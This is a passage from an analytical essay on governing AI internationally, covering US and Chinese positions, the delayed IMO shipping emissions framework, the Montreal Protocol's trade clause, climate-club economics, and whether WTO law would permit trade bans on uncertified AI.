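China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position at the same meeting. According to Xinhua, he said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, that countries should coordinate their rules and technical standards, and that they should soon agree on a global framework with broad consensus. In July, Xi Jinping had similarly called for "a consensus-based global governance framework" and for measures to prevent a loss of control, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, compiled these statements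 to show that China is open to a deal, so its selection is likely to be favourable.

China's support for a UN framework does not mean it would support the proposed body. A framework based on consensus would let China block any rule it disliked. Fu also said that countries have the right to choose AI technology, products and services according to their needs and the market, and he criticised exclusive groups that force others to take sides. He was evidently complaining about American export controls, but the same objection would apply to a rule that stopped Kenya from buying a Chinese model because China was uncertified. China has not said whether it would accept foreign inspectors or a trade penalty for breaking AI rules.

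The two governments have agreed to something much smaller than a binding standards body. The day after the Security Council meeting, as Xi was visiting the United States, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Within two days, the governments had announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two official texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side, match almost word for word, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither text mentions standards, verification or penalties.

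Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that early in November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". At the same meeting, Xi urged the United States and China to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Days before the meeting, the United States had moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

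These remarks are consistent if Trump would accept a few limits agreed directly with Xi but not rules made by an international body. On that reading, the United States will not join the proposed body before January 2029, when the next president takes office. A serious accident could change this. So could a different administration, since the United States signed the Council of Europe's treaty only a year before Kratsios's first speech. China might join a UN body that worked by consensus, but it would be much less likely to join one that could certify its regulators or ban its products, particularly if the United States stayed out.

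### How the United States helped delay a shipping standard

A powerful country can obstruct a binding standard as well as stay out of it. Since 2025 the United States has threatened trade penalties to obstruct one at the IMO, the UN's shipping agency.

The standard is the Net-Zero Framework, which would require ships to reduce the greenhouse gases they emit for each unit of energy they use. Ships that missed the targets would buy "remedial units", initially at $100 or $380 per tonne of excess emissions, depending on how far they missed. Part of the money would help developing countries switch to cleaner shipping. In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, after the United States walked out of the talks.

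The rules still needed formal adoption by two-thirds of the parties voting, and would then have taken effect through tacit acceptance. The United States could have objected and stayed outside them, but that would have helped it little. Inspectors in other countries' ports would have applied the rules to American ships anyway, and foreign ships carry most American trade. The United States therefore had more to gain from preventing adoption.

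On 10 October 2025, a week before the expected vote, the US secretaries of state, energy and transportation threatened countries that supported the framework. They listed visa restrictions for ships' crews, extra port fees, a possible ban on those countries' ships entering American ports, and sanctions on officials who promoted such policies. American officials had also warned governments about tariffs. The day before the vote, Trump wrote that the United States would not follow the rules in any form.

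The committee never voted on adoption. World Ports' *Discussions on adoption of Net-Zero Framework adjourned to 2026* (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia proposed a one-year adjournment, which passed by 57 votes to 49. An adjournment needs only a simple majority. In April, four-fifths of the votes cast had supported the framework. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, voted for it in April with the rest of the EU but abstained in October.

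The timing suggests that the threats changed some votes, but it is hard to say how many, because oil producers had opposed the framework from the start and some shipping countries had doubts about its cost. *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* (2025), by the campaign group Seas At Risk, blames the adjournment on a week of delaying tactics by a few countries. The adjournment also delayed an unrelated measure against air pollution in the north-east Atlantic, which the committee adopted the following spring.

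Member states spent 2026 trying to find a compromise. In May, IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez told them, "We are back on track, but we have to rebuild trust" (IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026)). Talks in September left the framework largely intact despite American pressure to weaken it (Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026)). But in late November, a working group ended without a text. Several delegations now argued that the pollution treaty did not allow mandatory payments at all (Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026)).

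The adjourned session was supposed to resume on 4 December 2026, but the IMO gave the day to its regular committee instead, and there was no vote. Members agreed on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the two levels of target with a single one, to be split at an unspecified later date, and does not give the new targets. It also includes a proposal from Saudi Arabia, Iraq and other countries to let companies that miss their targets invest in clean shipping projects and keep the returns. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned.

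Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divided membership would have found it harder to agree on the guidelines, verification and certification that the rules need (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). This is a fair point, since a standard is less useful if major countries refuse to apply it. But World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) finds that most countries supported the core design and a handful blocked it. Waiting for unity in effect gave those few a veto, which the IMO's voting rules do not provide.

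An AI body enforced through trade would give the United States an even stronger reason to oppose it early, because if it worked, American companies would lose customers whether or not the United States joined. The United States could use its market power to stop other governments from adopting a standard, just as it could use that power to help enforce one. Countries that rely on American models, chips and cloud services might be easier to pressure than those that send ships to American ports.

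### Could a treaty start without both powers?

States could begin with a framework convention, as Singapore suggested, and leave the most demanding duties to later protocols. The US Senate approved the UN climate convention, which required little of the United States, within months of its adoption in 1992. In July 1997, before the Kyoto conference, senators voted 95 to 0 against any protocol that set limits for the United States but not for developing countries. Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate. The approach has worked elsewhere, notably for the ozone layer, where the United States ratified both the general convention and the protocol that followed. Starting with a framework delays the argument over demanding duties until institutions and evidence exist, but a government that accepts the first treaty has no obligation to accept the next.

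Tacit acceptance could keep a compute threshold up to date, but only for states that had already joined. It could make joining harder for the United States, because the Senate might refuse to approve a treaty whose annexes could change without its consent, or insist that the United States opt in to each amendment.

A coalition could go ahead without the United States and China. The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines took effect in 1999, after 40 states had ratified it, and more than 160 have joined. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, although the United States greatly reduced its use of these mines. But members have left the treaty when they felt threatened. Finland, one of the two countries that launched the September 2026 call on AI, left in January 2026 because of the danger from Russia.

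AI would be harder for a coalition to regulate than landmines. A country can destroy its mines on its own, but most of the governments behind the September call depend on frontier models made elsewhere. They could agree on common tests and incident reports without much risk. If they barred uncertified American models, they would lose services their own companies use and might face the kind of retaliation the United States threatened at the IMO. WAICO can start with three ratifications, but no major Western economy has joined it. Two rival coalitions are therefore at least as likely as one that gradually becomes universal.

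The other possibility is a narrow agreement between the United States and China that others join later. The United States and the Soviet Union set a good precedent in 1963. In June, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed to set up a hotline. In August, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because the three could not agree on inspections, but each could detect most of the banned tests with its own equipment. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and more than 100 other countries joined. France and China, which were still developing their own weapons, refused.

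The new AI incident channel resembles the hotline and needs only an executive agreement. The next step could be a shared rule on models that could help terrorists make biological weapons. Such a rule would be easier to accept than certification by an international body, but it would need its own method of verification, because neither country can yet observe the other's model tests from a distance the way it could detect a nuclear explosion.

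## When does the threat of losing trade make states join and comply?

A coalition that started without the United States and China would need to give outsiders a reason to join. Supporters of trade penalties usually point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It restricts trade with countries that have not joined, and every UN member state now belongs to it.

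### How the Montreal Protocol treats outsiders

The trade clause, *Article 4* in the UN Environment Programme's online text, covers three kinds of goods. Parties had to stop importing the first group of chemicals from non-parties in January 1990 and stop exporting those chemicals to non-parties in January 1993. They also had to list products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-parties, although a party could opt out by objecting to the list. For products made with the chemicals but not containing them, the parties agreed only to decide by 1994 whether a ban was feasible.

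A non-party can escape the restrictions if it reports data showing that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and the parties agree that it does. A country that has joined the treaty but not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. An AI treaty could copy both rules. A country whose parliament refused to ratify could keep its trade by meeting the standard anyway, and a member that rejected a new testing rule would lose access only for the models the rule covered.

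The economist Scott Barrett regards the trade clause as the treaty's main incentive. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he says that parties never had to carry out the threat. It was credible because banning CFC imports also stopped production from moving to non-parties, which members wanted to prevent anyway. Brack, who has written a history of the trade provisions, says the negotiators later disagreed about whether attracting members or keeping industry from moving had mattered more.

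The treaty had other advantages. Ozone loss causes skin cancer everywhere, replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were the best placed to sell the replacements. Barrett calls these conditions "unusually favourable". The treaty also helped create some of them. Dugoua (2021) compared 14 possible CFC substitutes with similar industrial chemicals that had no connection to the treaty. A later version of the study used two methods. By the more cautious one, the treaty raised the number of patents mentioning the substitutes by about 135 per cent and the number of scientific articles by about 180 per cent.

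In 1990 the parties also created a Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' costs, and rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into it by July 2007. India had planned to expand its CFC production and at first refused to join. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* attributes India's decision to join in 1992 to a shrinking export market and the promise of payments. India joined after the parties had agreed on the fund and a few months before the export ban began, so the timing fits either explanation.

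Taiwan is a better test of the trade clause. It could not join because it is not in the UN, and it received nothing from the fund, yet it cut its CFC use broadly in line with the treaty. Fear of the trade bans is the most likely reason. So the clause probably did change behaviour, but in countries that could switch to substitutes at modest cost.

### Goods made with CFCs, and goods made with AI

In the 1980s, electronics manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with a CFC called CFC-113. The solvent evaporated, so customs officers could not tell whether a computer's boards had been cleaned with it. In 1993 the parties to the Montreal Protocol concluded, in UNEP's *Decision V/17*, that it was "not feasible" to restrict such products "at this stage", and asked their technical panel to keep reviewing the question. They never adopted a ban, and Barrett adds that the treaty fortunately did not need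 one.

The broader of the two import rules that Trager and colleagues suggest would cover both goods that contain an uncertified model and goods made using one. A regulator can examine the software of a medical scanner that runs on an uncertified model, just as it can check a refrigerator for CFCs. But inspecting a car wouldn't show whether its designers used such a model, just as inspecting a circuit board wouldn't show whether it was made using CFCs.

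This problem is bigger for AI than it was for CFCs. Only some industries used CFC solvents, whereas almost any company can use a model to write code, design parts or plan deliveries. Importers could require manufacturers to declare which models they used, but checking a declaration would mean searching company records in a country that had refused to cooperate. The proposed body would do better to restrict only the models themselves, online access to them and products that run on them. That would make the ban easier to enforce, but it would put much less pressure on countries that mainly export ordinary goods.

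### Do treaties with penalties work better?

The Montreal Protocol is a single, unusually successful case. To look for a general pattern, Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) conducted the first systematic review of research on treaties' effects. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies, 82 of which gave enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

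The studies measured very different things, such as child labour and pollution, so the researchers converted each result to a z-statistic:

z = estimated effect ÷ standard error of the estimate

This puts all the results on one scale. But z also rises with the amount of data, so it is better at showing how clear an effect is than how large it is.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that the only design choice linked to better results in these five areas was enforcement through consequences such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

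These results favour the proposed body over the September 2026 call, which includes verification but no penalties. They are less encouraging about the UN link. Treaties negotiated through UN agencies had no measurable effect, while those from economic organisations such as the OECD and the WTO did, and larger negotiating forums seemed to produce weaker results. Using trade as the penalty is unlikely to give an AI safety treaty the success rate of a trade treaty. Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement, probably because their members profit from keeping them, whereas an AI safety treaty would require states to accept burdens, as environmental treaties do.

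The evidence on enforcement has serious limits. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are. The review also counts many kinds of penalty as enforcement, so it does not test trade bans specifically. An average can also hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol, which is itself an environmental treaty. Poirier and Hoffman call for better research on when each mechanism works. They also found larger effects when researchers measured them soon after signing, which suggests that the negotiations themselves may change behaviour more than the later legal steps.

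### Free-riding and clubs

Penalties matter because a country can enjoy the benefits of a treaty without joining it. The economist William Nordhaus gives a simple formula for climate change. If each country looks after only itself, it will set a carbon price of

national price = country's share of world output × global damage per tonne

A country with 4 per cent of world output would set a carbon price of $1 a tonne when each tonne emitted does $25 of damage, because the other $24 of damage falls on other countries. AI creates a similar problem to the extent that a badly tested model harms people outside the country that approved it.

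According to Barrett, a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require a substantial change in behaviour, and fixing one of these often weakens another. The Kyoto Protocol lacked a real penalty. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but the limit for that period required the country's consent, so it could demand one generous enough to cancel out the penalty. If a treaty does have a real penalty, governments may weaken the rules so that they never face it. The penalty also has to apply to members that cheat, or outsiders could escape it by joining and then ignoring the rules.

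Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposes that countries with a minimum carbon price charge countries that don't have one a small tariff on all imports. He worked out what the United States would do if the price were $25 a tonne and every other high-income country had joined. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Tariff on outsiders | US result if it stays out | US result if it joins | Gain from joining |
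|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| 4% | −8.6 | 35.5 | 44.1 |

The tariff turns a loss of $8.2 billion for the United States into a gain of $44.1 billion, a difference of $52.3 billion. Only $15.6 billion of this comes from avoiding other countries' tariffs. The other $36.7 billion comes from imposing tariffs on the remaining outsiders, since a small tariff lets a large importer buy on better terms. The club therefore works largely because its members profit from punishing outsiders. Nordhaus notes that many other sanctions "penalize the penalizer", as when European sanctions on Russian energy companies raise energy prices in Europe.

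He then simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined without a tariff. At carbon prices up to $25, even very low tariffs brought in most or all of them. At $100, some stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff. With medium tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than a $50 target, because most regions chose to pay the tariff rather than join. Bourany (2024) also finds that a club can be wider only if its carbon tax is lower. A very strict AI standard could similarly cover less of the world's AI than a moderate one.

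### The joining threshold

A small example shows when a trade threat should work. Suppose that complying with the AI rules costs a country 1, and that losing access to the whole world market would cost it 4. If the loss is proportional to the members' share of that market, joining pays when

members' share × 4 > 1

so the members need more than a quarter of the market.

| Members' share of the world market | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining | Better choice |
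|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 1 | Stay out |
| 25% | 1.0 | 1 | Either |
| 40% | 1.6 | 1 | Join |

Now suppose the world has ten identical countries, each with a tenth of the market. With two members, staying out costs a third country 0.8, less than joining would, so it does not join. With three members, staying out costs 1.2, and the other seven join one after another. The first three need some other reason to join, such as concern about safety. If someone paid half of each new member's costs, two founders would be enough. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, calls participation a "strategic complement" when one country's joining makes others more willing to join, and a "substitute" when it makes them less willing. Free-riding tends to make participation a substitute, but a trade clause can make it a complement.

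The Montreal Protocol's negotiators made sure it would start well above any such threshold by requiring that countries accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption ratify it before it could take effect. The penalties tied to ICAO and FATF standards work in the same way, because they hurt countries whose airlines or banks depend on a few large markets.

Starting size matters even more if outsiders retaliate, which Nordhaus's model leaves out. Hagen and Schneider (2021) added retaliation and found that sanctions make membership more attractive if the coalition is large but less attractive if it is small. In a summary of the study, *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, they say that a climate club needs both Europe and the United States for its sanctions to work. Even when sanctions enlarge the club, the damage to trade can outweigh the benefit to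 the climate.

### When the target is the main supplier

The United States and Western Europe made most of the world's CFCs and were among the Montreal Protocol's first members. Members could therefore stop buying CFCs from non-members and get what they needed from one another. An AI coalition without the United States and China would be imposing trade restrictions on its own main suppliers.

The example changes for a large supplier, because foreign bans cannot take away its home market. If the United States accounted for 40 per cent of world demand for AI, a ban by every other country would cost it at most 2.4, instead of 4. Complying might also cost it more than 1, because it has so many frontier developers to license and inspect. If compliance cost it 3, no coalition would be large enough to make joining worthwhile.

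Second, the threat has to be believable. Suppose a coalition has 30 per cent of the market, so its ban would cost the supplier 1.2. Joining costs only 1, so the supplier should join if it is certain of the ban. But losing the supplier's models would also hurt the coalition's own hospitals, banks and software companies. If the supplier therefore puts the chance of a ban at only one in three, its expected loss is 0.4 and it stays out. It would join only if it put the chance above 83 per cent.

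Barrett describes the same weakness in Kyoto's emissions market, in which countries that cut emissions more than required could sell permits to others. Members could suspend a country from selling permits if it broke its own limit. Suspending a large seller would have raised the price of permits, so buyers had reason to oppose it, while other sellers would have gained. The two groups could have ended up fighting each other instead of the violator. In an AI coalition, members with their own AI companies might similarly welcome a ban on American models, even if the ban would be too damaging for other members to accept.

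Countries can lose less from a ban if they impose it together. Berlin School of Economics reports simulations of the 2012 sanctions on Iran and the 2014 sanctions on Russia, in which the countries imposing them lost less on average when they acted jointly than alone. Acting jointly would help an AI coalition less if none of its members could offer a good substitute for the banned models.

Retaliation would raise the cost further. In 2012 the EU began to charge foreign airlines for the carbon emissions of flights to and from Europe. China told its airlines not to pay and reportedly held up orders for Airbus aircraft, while the US Congress moved to let the government stop American airlines from taking part. The EU suspended the charge for long-haul flights later that year, even though few markets matter more to foreign airlines. The United States could retaliate over AI by imposing tariffs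 or visa restrictions, as it threatened to do over the shipping rules, or by withholding advanced chips.

The United States sometimes gives in to trade threats. In 2003, after the WTO had ruled against American steel tariffs, the EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state in the next year's presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start. But the EU had a ruling on its side and could easily buy oranges elsewhere, while the most capable AI models would be much harder to replace.

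Dependence in AI is also mutual. American developers want foreign customers to help pay for their data centres, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A coalition that included the Netherlands could threaten to withhold those machines. But withholding them would also reduce the supply of chips to the coalition's own companies, and the United States could respond by withholding the American parts that the machines contain. Such a threat would make more sense as a deterrent to retaliation than as a routine penalty for failing an audit.

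The situation would change if either of the main suppliers joined. If the United States joined, for example, members could replace most banned Chinese models with American ones, which would make the threat against China much more credible. But the arrangement would also look less like a safety measure and more like a trade bloc, which could make China more willing to retaliate than to join.

### Threats that members could carry out

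Without either supplier, the coalition would have to choose penalties that do little harm to its own members. The simplest is for governments to refuse to buy uncertified AI for their own use. They could do this without policing private companies, and could exempt any service they could not replace. Developers would lose contracts, though probably too few to change American or Chinese government policy.

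Members could also ban uncertified models from a few dangerous or sensitive uses that already have certified alternatives. A ban on uncertified models in DNA synthesisers, for example, would inconvenience only a few laboratories and would be easier to keep in place than a general ban, because fewer voters and businesses would want it lifted.

Another option is to admit a model that passes the required tests even if its home country has no certificate. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's treatment of non-parties that comply, except that the company would qualify instead of the country. An American developer could then keep its foreign customers while its government stayed out of the treaty. Banning one developer's model would also hurt importers less than banning all of a country's models, because they could switch to a competitor that had passed. But admitting models individually would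 give up the main aim of certifying countries, which is to make governments supervise all their developers, including those that do not export.

A charge on sales of uncertified AI would be closer to Nordhaus's tariff. Customers would keep the service at a higher price, and governments would collect some revenue. But the United States might not consider the charge mild. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. If many countries introduced the charge on the same day, it would be harder for the United States to pressure them one at a time into dropping it.

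The coalition could also ask less of some members. Iverson (2024) models a climate club with two tiers, in which second-tier countries avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price. In his model, the club achieves four and a half times as much abatement as countries would without cooperating, but only a third of the ideal amount. In an AI version, first-tier countries might have to license frontier models, while second-tier countries would only have to report incidents and secure their data centres. But the stable first tier in Iverson's model is the United States and the EU, so his result does not show that the arrangement would work without the United States.

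Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, suggests that clauses on trade with non-parties could help to bring the United States into a climate agreement, and cites similar clauses in the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. However, the Basel clause has not brought the United States into that convention. The United States signed it in 1990 but has never ratified it, although nearly every other country has. It still trades waste with many of the parties under separate agreements that the convention allows. An AI treaty would need to limit such agreements, or a large supplier outside the treaty could use them to avoid a ban on trade with non-parties.

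For smaller countries, rewards may work better than threats. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO or a separate organisation to share safe AI technology and widen access to its benefits. Members could offer computing time, trained evaluators or help with setting up a regulator, much as the Multilateral Fund paid for the switch away from CFCs. These rewards would not persuade the United States, but they could bring in enough countries to make a later trade threat more serious. They would also have to compete with what China offers through WAICO, whose members do not have to accept inspections.

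## Would world trade law allow the restrictions, and who would judge?

Nearly every country that might join an AI coalition belongs to the WTO, as do the United States and China. A coalition member that banned American or Chinese products would therefore have to defend the ban under world trade law. Suppose Canada has a certificate from the IAIO and bars products that use AI from uncertified countries. Varenia, the invented country that failed its first audit, can no longer sell its medical scanners in Canada and brings a WTO case.

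### Which duties would the ban breach?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods such as scanners. Its counterpart for services, the GATS, would probably cover an online chatbot.

| Rule | Goods (GATT) | Services (GATS) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all trading partners alike | Article I | Article II |
| Treat imports no worse than domestic products | Article III | Article XVII, in sectors the country has opened |
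| No bans or quotas | Article XI, for imports and exports | Article XVI, in sectors the country has opened |
| General exceptions | Article XX | Article XIV |
| Security exceptions | Article XXI | Article XIV *bis* |

Under Article I, Canada must give Varenian goods any advantage it gives to "like" goods from elsewhere. If it admits South Korean scanners because South Korea is certified but bars Varenian ones, it has to argue that the two are not "like" goods. Judges compare the goods' physical properties, uses, tariff classification and appeal to customers, and can also consider health risks. In 2001 the Appellate Body distinguished asbestos from safer fibres partly because asbestos causes cancer. Canada could use that reasoning against a scanner model that gave dangerous results, but a ban on all Varenian scanners would also block those that are as safe as the South Korean ones.

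Article III compares imports with Canada's own goods. The narrower of the two import rules looks only at where developers trained the AI, and Canada could apply it equally to Canadian scanners. The broader rule covers the whole supply chain and would exclude every scanner made in Varenia. Canada's good intentions would not help at this stage. In a 2014 dispute over the EU's ban on seal products, the Appellate Body looked at the ban's effect on competition and left the EU's reasons to be considered under the exceptions.

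An import ban also breaches Article XI, unless Canada is enforcing a rule that applies to its own products too. Article XI covers exports as well, so Canada would need a legal justification for refusing to sell AI chips to Varenia.

For chatbots, much depends on whether Canada has opened the relevant service sector. Antigua and Barbuda won a case on this point in 2005 against American laws on online gambling. The Appellate Body held that a complete ban in an open sector amounts to a quota of zero. It accepted that the laws protected public morals, but the United States could not show that it treated foreign and American websites taking bets on horse races alike. Canada would have a similar problem if it barred Varenian chatbots but tolerated Canadian ones built on uncertified models.

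Canada would therefore probably have to rely on an exception and prove that it applied. Article XX allows measures that are necessary to protect human life or health. Trager and colleagues list what judges consider: the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. As an alternative, Varenia would suggest admitting any scanner whose model passes a safety test. Canada could reply that a test is little evidence that next month's update will be safe, and that only a competent regulator in Varenia can monitor the developer.

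Even a necessary measure fails if a country applies it unfairly. The opening paragraph of Article XX, which lawyers call the chapeau, forbids "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail" and disguised restrictions on trade. The leading case on the chapeau concerned a scheme that certified whole countries.

### How a ban on shrimp failed, then passed

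Shrimp nets can trap and drown sea turtles. A turtle excluder device, a grid fitted inside the net, lets most turtles escape. Under a 1989 law, the United States barred shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban.

In October 1998 the WTO Appellate Body accepted the law's aim, because Article XX also allows measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources, but ruled that the United States had applied the law unfairly. American officials certified countries only if they required excluder devices with very few exceptions, and in practice ignored other ways of protecting turtles. The judges held that a government may set a single standard for its own territory but may not use an embargo to make other governments adopt "essentially the same" programme without considering their different conditions.

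The United States had turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even when it was caught with approved devices. The judges found this hard to reconcile with protecting turtles and inferred that American officials cared more about changing other governments' policies.

The United States had also treated its trading partners differently. It negotiated a turtle convention with countries in the Americas, but proposed no agreement to the four complainants until after the ban took effect. According to the WTO's introductory guide, the United States gave western hemisphere countries, mainly in the Caribbean, technical and financial help and more time to adapt. Countries that applied for certification had no formal hearing, and those that were refused received no written reasons and had no right of appeal.

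The United States kept the law and changed how it applied it. Malaysia challenged the new version and lost in October 2001. This time the WTO Appellate Body approved three features that an AI coalition could copy:

- **Serious negotiation.** The United States had proposed terms for an agreement in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia and helped to pay for the talks. The talks had not finished, but the judges did not require a concluded treaty.
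- **Flexibility.** A foreign programme now had to be "comparable in effectiveness", so a country could qualify without excluder devices if it protected turtles equally well.
- **Due process.** A country that seemed likely to fail would receive the reasons, suggestions for putting things right and a chance to send more information.

The approval was conditional. The ban remained lawful only while the United States continued to negotiate in good faith.

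### Would country certificates pass the same test?

An AI coalition could meet the negotiation condition fairly easily by inviting every country to help write the treaty. It would also need to offer similar countries similar terms, and it would repeat the American mistake if it gave allies three extra years to comply.

The trade lawyer Robert Howse argued in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* in 2002 that WTO law contains no separate duty to negotiate. On his reading, the United States lost on this point because it negotiated seriously with some countries and not others, and it would not have broken the rule if it had negotiated with none. His argument might help a country that had to act quickly after an AI accident, but a coalition with time to negotiate would be unwise to rely on it.

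Flexibility would be harder, because officials can compare turtle programmes by estimating how many turtles die, but they have no equally simple measure of how well a government supervises AI. If the IAIO insisted on the three licences that Trager and colleagues sketch, a country that relied on compulsory testing and heavy legal liability could say it faced another rigid standard. The IAIO would need to accept different systems that controlled the same risks. It would still start from a better position than the United States did in 1998, because many governments would have agreed on its standards.

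The "strong" version of the IAIO, in which members must ban uncertified AI to keep their certificates, has a more serious problem. Varenia might have safe scanners and an excellent regulator but lose its certificate because its clinics bought software from an uncertified neighbour. Canada would then struggle to explain how barring Varenian scanners protected Canadian patients. The 1998 judges said that perhaps the shrimp ban's "most conspicuous flaw" was its coercive effect on foreign governments' policy decisions, and the strong version depends on that kind of coercion.

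It is also unclear whether a country can ban a safe product because the exporting country is uncertified. By 2001 the United States was admitting turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries. The panel that first heard Malaysia's challenge considered this essential, but the Appellate Body did not rule on the point. Howse argued that the United States could lawfully have excluded such shrimp, because the judges had accepted that Article XX allows a country to make imports depend on the exporting government's policies.

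That is a reasonable reading, but no court has confirmed it. Canada's case would be stronger for models than for shrimp, because a model, unlike a shrimp, can change after it reaches the market. The case would be much weaker if Canada barred Varenian scanners that ran on a certified Korean model. Canada would face less legal risk if it admitted any product that passed an independent test, whatever the product's home country.

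### Could governments call it security?

Article XXI lets a government take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. But the action must also relate to nuclear materials or to arms and other supplies for military establishments, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

A panel first ruled on this exception in April 2019, when it decided Ukraine's complaint about Russian limits on road and rail traffic that stopped Ukraine from sending goods to Kazakhstan across its border with Russia. As the WTO's *Russia* (2019) records, Russia argued that the panel had no power to examine measures that a government defended under Article XXI.

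The panel disagreed, holding that judges can decide whether an emergency exists and that ordinary political or economic disputes do not qualify as one. In an emergency, a government has wide freedom to choose its response, as long as it acts in good faith and the response is plausibly connected to its security. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had been in crisis since 2014.

The United States lost in December 2022, when panels ruled on its 2018 tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. It had defended the tariffs as security measures, citing excess production around the world, but the panels found that the excess production was not an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the rulings and kept the tariffs, much as *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, had predicted.

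A country might be able to use Article XXI against a hostile state that was attacking it with AI. A ban on every uncertified country would be much harder to defend this way, because Canada would also have to claim an emergency in its relations with Varenia. The military category might cover some chip exports, but the IAIO deals only with civilian AI.

The American government maintains that judges should not rule on national security issues, which *U.S. Statements at the November 22, 2017, DSB Meeting* (2017) describes as "political in nature". If that view prevailed, the United States would have little legal basis to object when a coalition banned American models and called the ban a security measure.

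### The IAIO's own legal analysis

In a short legal appendix, Trager and colleagues conclude that the trade restrictions are compatible with trade law "prima facie", or at first sight. They acknowledge that lawyers disagree about whether trade law covers AI at all, and they assume that it does. Their conclusion seems too optimistic, because at first sight the restrictions would breach at least one of the main GATT duties, and the country imposing them would then have to prove that an exception applied.

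Its discussion of necessity is more convincing. Protecting lives is an important aim, and standards that many countries had agreed on would be good evidence that a restriction was reasonable. But the appendix says the outcome depends partly on whether the controls reduce AI risks, and no government has tried certifying whole countries for AI.

The appendix quotes "it considers necessary" from the security exception but leaves out the requirement of a war or other emergency. It also omits the shrimp dispute. The 2001 ruling in that dispute partly supports the appendix's argument, because it allows restrictions based on how goods are produced abroad, but it also shows that the IAIO needs flexible standards and an appeal procedure.

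The appendix mentions another exception, for measures that carry out UN Charter obligations on peace and security. Those obligations come mainly from binding decisions of the Security Council. Membership of a specialised agency does not create them, so a link to the UN would not be enough to trigger the exception.

### A waiver, as for conflict diamonds

WTO members can also agree in advance to suspend a rule. They did this for the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep rebel groups from financing wars with rough diamonds. Participating countries certify their rough diamonds and trade them only with one another. In May 2003 WTO members waived the GATT obligations that this restriction might breach, backdated to the start of that year, and have since renewed the waiver several times.

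The scheme closely resembles the IAIO because it cuts off whole countries, not just suspicious diamonds. With a waiver, an AI coalition would avoid most of the arguments about necessity and discrimination. The waiver would have to cover the GATS too, or restrictions on chatbots could still be challenged.

The WTO's founding agreement allows waivers in exceptional circumstances if three-quarters of all members approve, which means 125 of 166. Being absent has the same effect as voting against, so 42 members could block a waiver by staying away. However, members almost never vote and usually decide by consensus.

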